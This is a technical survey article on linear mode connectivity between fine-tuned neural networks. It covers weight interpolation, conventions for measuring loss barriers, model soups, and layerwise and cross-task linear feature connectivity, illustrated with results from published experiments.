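# Linear mode connectivity and interpolation between models fine-tuned from a common base

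## Fine-tuned models, weight interpolation and loss barriers

Two trained neural networks have linear mode connectivity when every point on the straight line between their weights is itself a network that works about as well as they do. Engineers care about this property because it lets them combine models by averaging. Someone who has adapted one pretrained network in two different ways can average the corresponding weights of the two results and often obtain a third usable model without further training. *Self-Soupervision* (Fuller, Green and Shelhamer, 2026) uses the common name "model soups" for such averages and notes that a soup takes no more computation to run than any one of the models in it. The design of neural networks does not guarantee that averaging will work, and it normally fails badly for two networks trained separately from scratch.

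### Networks as points in weight space

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, adds a vector of offsets, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry. One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the result is the activation of one hidden unit. The entries of all the matrices and offsets are the network's weights, which form one long vector θ. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has about 274,000 weights, while the larger language models have billions. A network of a given architecture is therefore a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and we can, at least formally, add, subtract or average any two networks of the same architecture.

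Training changes θ step by step to lower a loss L(θ), a single number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on average over a dataset. For a language model the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next; perplexity is the exponential of that loss. Pretraining is the long first run on broad data, and it produces the base model, with weights θ0. Fine-tuning continues the training from θ0 on a smaller dataset chosen for some task. Two fine-tuning runs from one base give two networks, θ1 and θ2, and weight interpolation forms the networks between them:

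θ(α) = αθ1 + (1−α)θ2, with α between 0 and 1.

The task vector of a fine-tuned model is its weights minus the base weights, so the two models here have task vectors τ1 = θ1 − θ0 and τ2 = θ2 − θ0. Task arithmetic changes a model by adding or subtracting scaled task vectors, for instance θ0 + τ1 + τ2 to combine two skills, or θ0 − τ1 to weaken one. Interpolation is the special case in which the two coefficients sum to one, since substituting θ1 = θ0 + τ1 and θ2 = θ0 + τ2 into θ(α) = αθ1 + (1−α)θ2 gives θ(α) = θ0 + ατ1 + (1−α)τ2.

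The features of a network at layer ℓ, written f(ℓ)(θ; x), are the vector of activations it computes there for an input x. The features of the final layer are the logits, which consist of one score for each class, or for each possible next token, before the network turns the scores into probabilities. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes mixing weights from mixing logits. Mixing logits means running both networks and averaging their scores, whereas mixing weights creates a single new network whose internal computation neither parent performed.

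### Why the average should fail

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, even when it is a linear function of its input. Take a network with two layers and one weight in each, so that its output is w2·w1·x, and suppose the right answer is always x itself. Any pair of weights whose product is 1 solves the task perfectly, including (4, ¼) and (¼, 4). The average of these two pairs is (2.125, 2.125), which multiplies the input by about 4.5. With (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), the average multiplies it by 25.5, and the error grows without limit as the pairs become more lopsided. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that the loss on the straight line between two perfect solutions can also be arbitrarily high for a wider class of networks.

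A second obstacle, which arises only in networks with several units in a layer, is that the order of the hidden units is arbitrary. For example, a network with two hidden units might compute ReLU(x) in the first and ReLU(−x) in the second, then output the first minus the second, which equals x for every x. Swapping the two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves this output unchanged.

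| Network | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | x |
| B (A with its units swapped) | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | x |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A and B compute the same function, but their average retains none of it. In general, reordering the units of a layer doesn't change the network's output for any input, provided the next layer is adjusted to match. For a permutation matrix P, the layer's weights W and offsets b become PW and Pb, and the next layer's weights V become VPᵀ. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) put the number of such reorderings at 10^3498 for a plain network with three layers of 512 units, and at 10^55109 for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The random seed alone determines which of the equivalent versions a training run reaches.

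The damage is just as clear in full-sized models. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) interpolated between two large, separately trained vision transformers that classified 85.8% and 83.0% of the ImageNet test images correctly. The network halfway between them classified only 0.1% correctly, which is chance level for a thousand classes.

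### Measuring a barrier

A loss barrier is the amount by which the loss rises on the way from one network to the other. As a formula,

B = max over α of [ L(θ(α)) − baseline(α) ],

and the disagreements in the literature are about the baseline. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, compare with the worse endpoint, max(L(θ1), L(θ2)). Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, compare with the chord, αL(θ1) + (1−α)L(θ2), which is the straight line drawn between the two endpoint losses. The two conventions can give opposite verdicts on the same pair of networks. Suppose the losses along a line are as follows:

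| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of θ(α) | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.80 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| Chord | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Loss above the chord | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

No network on the line between the two models has a higher loss than the worse endpoint, so there is no barrier relative to that endpoint. There is still a barrier of 0.30 relative to the linear interpolation of the endpoint losses, because the loss of the midpoint network is that far above their average.

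A third baseline, the plain mean of the two endpoint losses, is older and still common. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) used it in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, with classification error in place of loss, and Kiss and colleagues and Li and Shen use it with loss. In the example it gives a barrier of 2.00 − 1.50 = 0.50, with the maximum at α = 1, where the models are not mixed at all. Even a perfectly straight loss curve would score 0.50. For this reason, the appendix to *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), a study of networks that generalise long after they have memorised their training data, adopts the chord. The three baselines coincide when the endpoints have equal loss, so the choice made little difference for Frankle and colleagues, who were comparing runs on the same task. It matters more for models fine-tuned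 on different tasks. A network fine-tuned on street signs and one fine-tuned on satellite photographs will have very different losses on street signs, so a reported barrier is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. The worse-endpoint convention is the most lenient, because if one endpoint is useless on the task, almost any interpolated model will do no worse.

Two networks are linearly mode connected when B is close to zero. How close is a matter of judgement, but Frankle and colleagues allowed error to rise by less than two percentage points, checked at 30 evenly spaced values of α. Most definitions also require the two endpoints to have about the same loss. Fuller and colleagues drop that requirement and use accuracy instead of loss. At every α, the mixture must be at least as accurate as the weighted average of the endpoints' accuracies, which is the chord convention with the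 inequality reversed. In the cases they list that meet this definition, the models share a starting point but differ in, for example, data order, learning rate, intermediate training data or reward. They add a case of their own, in which four models continued training from a common starting point, each with a different self-supervised method, and were then fine-tuned on labelled images. They tested 64 mixtures of these models, including some that put all the weight on one model. On all eight test sets, the best mixture combined more than one model and the worst was a single model.

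Kiss and colleagues looked at the best point on the line between two networks, rather than the worst point, which determines the barrier. They used wide ResNet-20 networks and first put their units in matching order. Moving a tenth of the way from one network towards the other raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. A step in a random direction produced no gain, so this small improvement evidently depends on the other network's weights.

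Linear connectivity is a stronger property than general mode connectivity, which requires only that some low-loss path, straight or curved, connect two models. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) constructs curved low-loss paths between independently trained image generators, and between independently trained models that match images to captions. Such a path does not justify averaging the two models' weights, because the midpoint of the straight line between them may lie far from the path, where the loss could be high.

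### Aligning independently trained networks

Independently trained networks usually need their units aligned before their weights can be usefully averaged. In 2022, Ainsworth and colleagues searched for the reordering of one network's units that brings its weights closest to the other's, and obtained the first barrier-free line between separately trained ResNets, though only with networks many times wider than the standard ones. Width alone may explain part of this result, since *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that averages of sufficiently wide networks match the originals with no reordering. Reordering is not enough for transformers, because they allow other changes that leave the function intact, such as rotating the vector that every layer reads from and writes to. Theus and colleagues took these into account and found the first low-barrier lines between independently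 trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 models. In June 2026, Li and Shen extended the method to models with billions of weights by adjusting both networks at once, using gradient descent on the loss along the line. This cut the barrier between two Pythia-1B models from 4.60 to 0.23, whereas matching the weights by similarity alone left it at 4.75. The barrier fell from 3.74 to 0.18 for Pythia-6.9B and from 8.10 to 1.53 for OLMo-7B. The remaining OLMo-7B barrier is still large, with perplexity of about 52 at the midpoint compared with 11 or 12 at the ends.

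Models fine-tuned from the same base start with their units in the same order, and fine-tuning normally moves the weights only a short distance, so interpolating between these models usually doesn't require aligning their units first.

### Low loss, linear features, linear behaviour

People often conflate three claims about the line between two networks. The claim about loss is that L(θ(α)) stays low. The claim about features is that, at each layer, the features of θ(α) are close to the same mixture of the parents' features, αf(ℓ)(θ1; x) + (1−α)f(ℓ)(θ2; x). The claim about behaviour is that an observable property of the model's answers, such as accuracy, verbosity or how often it refuses a request, changes in proportion to α.

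*Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof that linear features constrain the loss for classifiers. Suppose each parent misclassifies at most a fraction ε of the test set, and the interpolated network's logits are proportional to a weighted average of the parents' logits. On any input that both parents classify correctly, the correct class has the highest logit in both, and therefore in any weighted average of the two. The interpolated network can then misclassify only inputs that at least one parent misclassifies, which are at most a fraction 2ε of the test set.

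A similar argument applies to the loss. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is a convex function of the logits, so the loss of averaged logits is never more than the average of the losses. If the logits mix exactly linearly, the loss curve therefore lies on or below the straight line between the endpoint losses. The loss can still vary widely along the path if the endpoints have very different losses. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports this combination of linear features and varying loss for models fine-tuned on different tasks. There is no similar proof that a loss curve on or below the line implies linear features. The loss reduces thousands of features to one number, so many different sets of logits have the same loss. For example, exchanging the scores of two wrong classes leaves the loss unchanged.

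Behaviour is tied even more loosely to features. Suppose a model must either answer a question or refuse it, and the logit for answering exceeds the logit for refusing by 3 in θ1 and by −1 in θ2. If the logits are linear along the line, the gap at α is 4α − 1. A model that always takes the higher-scoring option then switches from refusing to answering at α = 0.25 and doesn't change anywhere else. A model that samples according to its probabilities answers 27% of the time at α = 0, 73% at the midpoint and 95% at α = 1, whereas proportional change would give 61% at the midpoint. An early choice like this can determine most of a long reply.

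Yang and colleagues interpolated between two versions of the language model Qwen3-4B, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length first. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the share of replies with extended reasoning rose from 0% with a weight of 0.3 on the reasoning model to 64% with 0.5 and 100% with 0.7. Yet the internal features they examined changed smoothly, with the main direction of variation correlating at 0.974 with the interpolation weight.

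Low loss does not guarantee that a merged model keeps the original models' abilities either. After Li and Shen reduced the barrier between the Pythia-1B models to 0.23, the merged model scored 64.4% on a set of science questions, compared with 83.9% for the original. On a test of physical common sense, where guessing yields 50%, it scored 56.4%, compared with 71.0%. This may be partly because they tuned the alignment on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on held-out text from the same collection. On that held-out text, the model a tenth of the way along the line had a perplexity of 13.0, lower than the 17.7 and 17.6 of the two originals, which suggests that the tuning had adapted the mixtures to that kind of text as well as aligning the networks.

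Yang and colleagues infer linear mode connectivity from the weights alone, since the cosine similarity between their two models exceeds 0.99 in every layer. But a high cosine similarity shows only that the models differ little relative to the size of the weights they share. It does not measure the loss between them. Their formal argument assumes that the region of low loss around the base is roughly convex, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The accuracies they measured at intermediate points are much better evidence. On the Qwen3-4B pair, average accuracy was 81.0%, 85.3% and 89.9% at the three mixtures, compared with 78.4% and 88.2% for the two original models.

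## Two runs split from one checkpoint: connection in loss, then in features

Two networks may share only their random initial weights, or also the first few thousand steps of training, or a whole pretraining run. The simplest way to find out how much they must share before averaging their weights works is to train both on one task and let the runs differ only in chance events, such as the order of the data.

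### How much training two runs must share

Frankle and colleagues trained an image classifier for k steps, copied it, and trained both copies to completion on the same images. The two runs differed only in the order of the images and the random alterations applied to them. The researchers then measured how far classification error rose along the straight line between the two networks' final weights, and repeated the procedure for many values of k.

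With k = 0, the copies shared only their initial weights, and error on the line between them rose to the level of random guessing for four of the five standard networks. The exception was LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), where error rose by less than one percentage point. As k grew, the barrier shrank, and for every network it fell below the two-point threshold early in training.

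| Network | Dataset | Earliest split after which the copies connect | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | initialisation | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures are for error on test images. On the training images, the barrier was slightly higher for the two ImageNet networks, and for Inception-v3 it did not fall below the threshold at any k tested.

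A later split also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which alone could shrink the barrier. Frankle and colleagues checked this on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by giving both copies the full number of training steps regardless of k and restarting the learning-rate schedule at the split. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the earlier experiment. The state of the network at the split therefore determines whether the copies connect, at least for training runs of this length.

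They also found that connection coincides with successful training in heavily pruned networks. They removed 83% of ResNet-20's weights, reset the rest to their values at step k, and trained again. With k = 0, the pruned network was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full one, and two copies of it did not connect. From about k = 500, the copies connected, and the pruned network began to match the full network's accuracy at roughly the same k.

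### Pretraining as the shared start

Fine-tuning two models from one base resembles this experiment with a very large k, except that the shared training uses different data from the fine-tuning. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) tested whether the connection still holds when the data changes. Their base network was trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The new tasks used chest X-rays, everyday photographs, clip art and quick line drawings. For each task, they trained one pair of networks from the pretrained weights and another pair from random weights.

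The pretrained pairs generally had no barrier, and some mixtures did slightly better than either endpoint. The pairs trained from random weights had clear barriers even when both networks started from the same weights, as Frankle and colleagues found at k = 0. Since X-rays and line drawings look little like ImageNet photographs, the shared training evidently doesn't have to resemble the task.

One might put this down to distance, because fine-tuned networks stay close together. Neyshabur and colleagues measured the Euclidean distances between the weights:

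| Task images | Two fine-tuned networks | A fine-tuned network and the base | Two networks trained from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 165 | 815 |
| Clip art | 178 | 157 | 822 |
| Line drawings | 219 | 195 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 237 | 255 |

For three of the tasks, the two networks trained from random weights were much further apart than the two fine-tuned ones. For X-rays, they were only about a quarter further apart but still had a barrier between them, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

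The table also allows a rough estimate of the angle between the two networks' task vectors. If both networks in a pair moved equally far from the base, the angle is about 70 degrees for the three kinds of everyday image and 50 degrees for X-rays. Two random directions in a space this large would be almost exactly at right angles, so the two runs moved partly in a common direction, though much of their movement was not shared.

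The fine-tuned networks also did not end up with the same features. Neyshabur and colleagues compared them with centered kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks arrange the same set of inputs. For a pair of X-ray networks fine-tuned from the base, the score was 0.82 in the first block of layers and only 0.16 in the last. Pairs trained from random weights scored no higher than 0.05 in any layer. The absence of a barrier between the fine-tuned networks therefore cannot be explained simply by the two runs having produced the same network.

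### Which tuning choices preserve the connection

Language models gave similar results, with an important exception. In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) worked mainly with T5-base, a pretrained text-to-text transformer. Their two main tasks were MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension test. They changed one setting at a time between the two runs and evaluated 24 mixtures on the line between the two fine-tuned models.

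The experiments compared full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with adapter tuning, which freezes the base and trains small new modules inserted into it. Adapter tuning trains about 2.4% as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

| Difference between the two runs | Full fine-tuning | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Data order | connected | slight dip near the midpoint |
| Random initialisation | generally connected | large drop in performance |
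| Separate halves of the MNLI training data | connected | connected |

For full fine-tuning, "random initialisation" means that Qin and colleagues added a different sample of random noise to the pretrained weights before each run. For adapters, it means that the new modules started from different random values. Qin and colleagues suggest that having more trainable parameters may improve connectivity, but another explanation seems to fit the table better. Adapters with different initial values share a frozen base, but their trained parts have no common start, so their hidden units need not be in the same order. When the two runs began with the same adapter weights and differed only in data order, the dip was negligible. It is better to initialise adapters identically if they will be averaged. The differently initialised adapters did have a curved low-loss path between them, but this does not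 help with averaging.

Models fine-tuned on separate halves of MNLI also connect, so the connection does not depend on both having memorised the same examples. Under full fine-tuning, training for longer did not weaken the connection as long as both runs had the same number of steps (10,000, 30,000 or 50,000). The connection was weaker when one run was longer than the other.

Qin and colleagues also fine-tuned pairs of models on two different datasets for the same kind of task, such as film reviews and Yelp reviews for judging sentiment. Along the line from one model to the other, performance on the first model's dataset fell and performance on the second's rose, almost without interruption. Performance on either dataset never dropped far below that of both endpoints. Zhou, Chen and colleagues studied models fine-tuned for different kinds of task in 2024.

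### What averaging gains in practice

People who fine-tune a model usually try many settings, keep the model that does best on held-out data, and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) proposed averaging the models instead. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, 72 times on ImageNet, choosing the learning rate, training length and other settings at random. They tested several ways of using the 72 models on ImageNet and on five "shifted" test sets, which include sketches and artistic renditions of the same kinds of object.

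| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Mean accuracy on the shifted sets | Networks to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% | 1 |
| Uniform soup (average of all 72) | 79.97% | 51.45% | 1 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% | 1 |
| Ensemble (average of the logits) | 81.19% | 50.77% | 72 |

Wortsman and colleagues made the greedy soup by ranking the models by held-out accuracy and adding them to the average in that order, keeping each one only if the average's held-out accuracy did not fall. This check helps because models fine-tuned from one base do not always average well, and Wortsman and colleagues name high learning rates as a likely cause.

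The gain on ordinary ImageNet images was modest, at 0.65 percentage points for CLIP and 0.16 for ViT-G, a much larger vision transformer. ViT-G's greedy soup reached 90.94%, just above the best published result of the time. CLIP gained nearly three points on the shifted images. Fuller and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 with a different base, a vision transformer pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. Their greedy soup of ordinary fine-tuned models beat the best single model by 0.29 points on ImageNet. On artificially corrupted images, a uniform soup of the same models scored 30.9%, compared with 28.7% for the best single model and 30.0% for an ensemble.

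Wortsman and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the midpoint between two models with the mean accuracy of the two endpoints. The midpoint's advantage over that mean tended to be larger when the angle between the two task vectors was larger. That makes sense if averaging helps by combining what differs between two runs, since two nearly identical models differ too little for averaging to help much.

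If the logits were exactly linear in the weights over the region containing the models, soups and ensembles would behave identically, because the averaged network's logits would equal the average of the models' logits. The accuracies in the table are close to what we would expect if the logits were approximately linear. The uniform soup is 1.2 points below the ensemble on ImageNet and 0.7 points above it on the shifted sets, although both use all 72 models. Similar accuracy is only indirect evidence of linearity, and direct evidence requires examining the features themselves.

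### Measuring the features

Zhou and colleagues did this in 2023. They defined layerwise linear feature connectivity (LLFC) as follows. Two networks have it on a dataset if, for every layer ℓ and every α between 0 and 1, there is a positive number c such that

c · f(ℓ)(αθ1 + (1−α)θ2) = αf(ℓ)(θ1) + (1−α)f(ℓ)(θ2)

on the inputs in the dataset. The features of the interpolated network then point in the same direction as the interpolated features of the two parents, though their length may differ. The factor c can depend on the layer and on α.

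They made most of their pairs in the same way as Frankle and colleagues:

- a plain network with three hidden layers on MNIST, split at initialisation
- VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, split after 5 of 160 epochs
- ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, split after 14 of 90 epochs

They also tested pairs of independently trained networks after reordering their units to match, including a ResNet-20 with 32 times the usual width. For each test image and layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the interpolated network's features and the interpolation of the two original networks' features, at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

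The similarity was close to 1 in nearly all layers for every pair that had linear mode connectivity, and c was close to 1 in most cases. The similarity between the two parents was clearly lower, so the result doesn't simply reflect parents with the same features. Independently trained networks without matching deviated far more from the relation.

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested whether one network can use the other's features. They fed the output of one network's lower layers directly into the other's upper layers, with no further training.

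| Network | Error of the two originals | Error of the joined networks, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, MNIST | 1.9% and 1.8% | 1.9% to 2.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.9% and 7.1% | 6.9% to 11.8% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8.7% and 8.6% | 9.0% to 13.4% |

They describe the joined networks' errors as close to the originals'. That is generous for some joins, since joining VGG-16 at its worst layer raises the error by about 70%. But guessing would give a 90% error on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, so each network can use most of what the other encodes.

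### From linear features to low loss

If LLFC holds at the output with c = 1, the logits mix exactly linearly, and the convexity argument given earlier keeps the loss on or below the chord. Two parents with equal loss then have linear mode connectivity. In symbols, with z1 and z2 for the parents' logits on an input with correct answer y,

L(θ(α)) = mean of loss(αz1 + (1−α)z2, y) ≤ αL(θ1) + (1−α)L(θ2).

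Real networks satisfy the relation only approximately, but if the errors are small, so is the barrier. Cross-entropy changes by at most 2δ when no logit changes by more than δ, so logit errors of up to δ can create a barrier of at most 2δ.

The factor c needs more care. Suppose the interpolated network's logits are the right mixture multiplied by a number s between 0 and 1 (so s = 1/c). Logits that are all zero have a loss of ln K when there are K classes, and convexity then gives

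L(θ(α)) ≤ s·[αL(θ1) + (1−α)L(θ2)] + (1−s)·ln K.

With ten classes and s = 0.95, the loss can exceed the chord by at most 0.12. When s is close to zero, the bound allows a loss near that of guessing, even though shrinking all the logits by the same factor changes neither the predicted class nor the accuracy. LLFC with an arbitrary c therefore protects accuracy but not loss, so the finding that c is usually near 1 matters for the loss.

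### Two conditions that produce linear features

Zhou and colleagues proved that layerwise linear feature connectivity (LLFC), with c = 1, follows from two conditions in ReLU networks. One is on each layer's ReLU step, which acts on the pre-activations, and the other is on the layer's weight matrix.

**Weak additivity** is the requirement that ReLU act like a linear function on mixtures of the two parents' pre-activations, a1 and a2:

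ReLU(αa1 + (1−α)a2) = α·ReLU(a1) + (1−α)·ReLU(a2), for all α between 0 and 1.

For a single unit, this holds exactly when a1 and a2 don't have opposite signs. If they are 2 and 4, ReLU changes neither them nor their mixtures. If they are 2 and −2, ReLU of their midpoint is 0, while the average of the separate outputs is 1. So weak additivity means that, on a given input, no unit has a positive pre-activation in one network and a negative one in the other.

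**Commutativity** concerns the matrices. Let W1 and W2 be the two networks' matrices at some layer, and h1 and h2 the features that enter it. The condition is

W1h1 + W2h2 = W1h2 + W2h1,

which means that swapping the two networks' features leaves the sum unchanged. Moving everything to one side turns it into (W1 − W2)(h1 − h2) = 0. The reason this matters becomes visible when one multiplies out what the interpolated layer does to interpolated features:

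(αW1 + (1−α)W2)(αh1 + (1−α)h2) = αW1h1 + (1−α)W2h2 − α(1−α)(W1 − W2)(h1 − h2).

The first two terms on the right are the mixture that LLFC requires, and the last term is the error. Commutativity makes the error zero, and the offsets already mix linearly. Weak additivity then carries the result through ReLU to the next layer. Both networks receive the same input, so h1 − h2 is zero in the first layer, which gives the base case. Repeating the argument layer by layer gives LLFC throughout the network.

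The error term also explains the failure of the two-weight network described earlier, where the average of (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) multiplied its input by about 4.5 instead of 1. The second-layer weights of the two solutions differ by 3.75, and their first-layer features differ by 3.75x in the opposite direction. The product of these differences is −14.06x, and subtracting a quarter of it, −3.52x, from the correct answer x gives 4.52x.

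Because the error is a product of two differences, it shrinks quickly as the networks get closer. If the weights and the features each differ by 10%, the error is of the order of 1%. This is a good reason to expect features to change linearly between models that have moved only a short way from a common base. It also explains why matching the units of independent networks helps. The matching methods of Ainsworth and colleagues minimise the difference in either weights or features, which reduces the error.

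Zhou and colleagues checked both conditions in trained networks. Violations of weak additivity were negligible in connected pairs compared with those in independently trained pairs. For commutativity, they showed that the mismatch is negligible next to the separate differences in weights and in features. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the mismatch is the product of those two differences, and a product of two small differences is bound to be smaller than either. Their ResNet-20 comparison is more informative, because it found a far smaller mismatch in pairs with linear mode connectivity than in pairs without it.

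The proof covers feed-forward ReLU networks, and all of these measurements come from small image classifiers, so they don't by themselves establish that the features of large transformers mix in the same way.

### Does LLFC merely restate LMC?

Low loss along the line and linear features occurred together in every pair that Zhou and colleagues tested, so LLFC could be just a restatement of linear mode connectivity. The proof above does not rule this out, because it shows only that linear features imply low loss. A pair of networks with low loss on the line between them, but whose features combine according to some other rule, would show that the two properties are different.

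*Do We Really Need Permutations?*, published in October 2025, describes such a case. It concerns independently trained networks of up to 32 times the normal width, with no matching of units. The proposed rule is layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity (LEWC):

f(ℓ)(αθ1 + (1−α)θ2) = α^ℓ · f(ℓ)(θ1) + (1−α)^ℓ · f(ℓ)(θ2).

In the merged network, each parent's contribution is multiplied again by its mixing weight, α or 1−α, at every layer. This follows from weak additivity and reciprocal orthogonality (W1h2 = 0 and W2h1 = 0) if the networks have no bias terms. Reciprocal orthogonality means that each network's weight matrix maps the other network's features to zero, so the two parents' signals don't interact in the merged network.

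Reciprocal orthogonality is nearly the opposite of commutativity. If W1h2 and W2h1 are both zero, commutativity holds only if W1h1 + W2h2 is also zero, meaning the two networks' own signals cancel. The paper's measurements show that commutativity fails in these wide networks, and that W1h2 becomes small relative to W1h1 as width increases. Even weak additivity holds for a different reason, which is that most units are close to zero in any one network, and the few strongly active units of one network rarely coincide with those of the other.

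The average of two such networks works fairly well. At the midpoint, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 1.3 percentage points for VGG-11 at 16 times its normal width and by 2.7 points for ResNet-20 at 32 times. The ResNet-20 figure would narrowly fail the two-point test of Frankle and colleagues. The exponential factors shrink the logits, so the loss barrier approaches zero only when one rescales them. The effect also depends on strong weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero during training. With a much weaker penalty, large barriers returned for both networks and the rule no longer held in the deeper layers.

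The direct test of the rule has a weakness, because the paper compares features only at α = ½. There, LEWC makes the merged features (½)^ℓ times the sum of the parents' features. This is proportional to their average, so it also satisfies LLFC, with c = 2^(ℓ−1). Cosine similarity ignores length, so it cannot distinguish the two relations at this point. They differ at α = 0.25, where LLFC weights the parents 25 to 75 in every layer, whereas LEWC weights them about 4 to 96 by the third layer and still more unevenly after that. The case for a separate rule therefore rests mainly on the failure of commutativity.

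Even so, that failure answers the sceptic, because it shows that low loss along a line does not determine how the features combine. LLFC is a further property of the networks that have it. Networks split from a common checkpoint seem to follow LLFC rather than the exponential rule, because Zhou and colleagues found linear features at α = 0.25 and 0.75 as well as at the midpoint. Their joined networks also support this. If the upper layers of one network had not responded to the features of the other, the joined networks would have done no better than chance, but most of those on CIFAR-10 classified about 90% of images correctly.

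## Models fine-tuned on different tasks: the experiments of Zhou et al. (2024)

Up to 2023, the direct evidence for linear features came from pairs of networks that had learned the same task. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one base model on different tasks, such as recognising digits rotated by different angles, and measured their features. When they interpolated the weights of two fine-tuned networks, the resulting network's features were still close to the interpolated features of the original two. They named this relation cross-task linearity (CTL).

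### Why a loss barrier is the wrong test

Zhou et al.'s definition of linear mode connectivity requires two models and every interpolation between them to have about the same loss on one dataset. Two models fine-tuned on different tasks don't meet this requirement because their own losses already differ. For example, if a model fine-tuned on street signs has a loss of 0.2 on street signs, and a model fine-tuned on satellite photographs has a loss of 3.0 on street signs, the loss has to rise from 0.2 to 3.0 along the line between them, even if the interpolated models perform well. Measuring loss on the pretraining task doesn't avoid the problem either, because fine-tuning often makes a model forget part of that task.

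Zhou and colleagues therefore describe such models as connected in their features but not in the loss landscape. By this they mean only that the endpoints have unequal losses, not that there is a barrier between them. By the convexity argument given earlier, the loss cannot rise above the chord if the logits mix linearly, so the midpoint in this example has a loss of at most 1.6. This bound is weak because a model with a loss of 1.6 may be nearly useless on street signs, so one has to look at the features to learn what a mixture keeps from each parent.

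### From proportional to approximately equal features

Two models fine-tuned from one base satisfy CTL if, at every layer ℓ and for every α between 0 and 1,

f(ℓ)(αθ1 + (1−α)θ2) ≈ αf(ℓ)(θ1) + (1−α)f(ℓ)(θ2)

on the inputs of both tasks. The street-sign model's features on satellite photographs count as much as its features on street signs.

| Property | What it requires along the line | Losses of the two models | Tasks |
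|---|---|---|---|
| LMC | about the same loss | about equal | one |
| LLFC | features proportional to the mixture | may differ | one |
| CTL | features approximately equal to the mixture | may differ | may differ |

Unlike LLFC, CTL also requires the interpolated network's features to be about as long as the interpolation of its parents' features. Under the exponential rule proposed in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, that paper's very wide, separately trained networks satisfy LLFC at the midpoint but clearly fail CTL, because by the sixth layer the midpoint network's features are only 1/32 as long as the average of the parents' features.

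CTL is the looser notion in one respect, because "approximately equal" has no threshold. A pair of models satisfies CTL to some degree, and the size of the remaining error is important.

### The models and the two measures

Zhou and colleagues tested four kinds of network on pairs of different tasks:

| Network | Pretraining data | Fine-tuning tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, hidden layers of 100 units | upright MNIST digits | digits rotated by 22.5°, 45°, 67.5° or 90° | 6 |
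| ResNet-18 | five classes of CIFAR-100 | four other groups of five classes | 6 |
| ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 (vision transformers) | images with captions (CLIP) | eight image datasets, including cars, textures, traffic signs and house numbers | 28 for each network |
| T5-base | general text | six text datasets, including film reviews, exam questions and news summaries | 15 |

For each input x and layer ℓ, m denotes the mixture of the parents' features, αf(ℓ)(θ1; x) + (1−α)f(ℓ)(θ2; x). The first measure, also used in the 2023 experiments, is the cosine similarity between m and the features of the interpolated network. The baseline is again the cosine similarity between the two parents' features at the same layer.

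The second measure is a length coefficient:

coef = |f(ℓ)(θ(α); x)| · cosine / |m|.

The numerator is the length of the component of the interpolated network's features along m. A coefficient of 1 means this component is as long as m, and 0.5 means it is half as long. In LLFC notation, the coefficient is 1/c.

The T5 experiments required an extra step because texts differ in length. Zhou et al. averaged the encoder's features over all input tokens. In the decoder, which writes the answer, they used only the features at the first generated token, so the T5 results don't cover the rest of the answer.

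### What they found in each layer

Zhou and colleagues measured all six pairs at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, in every layer of the plain networks and every block of ResNet-18. They plotted the deviation, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity averaged over the test inputs. It stayed close to 0 throughout, with little variation between inputs. The baseline deviation between the two parents was clearly larger, except where the parents' features nearly coincided. The length coefficients clustered around 1.

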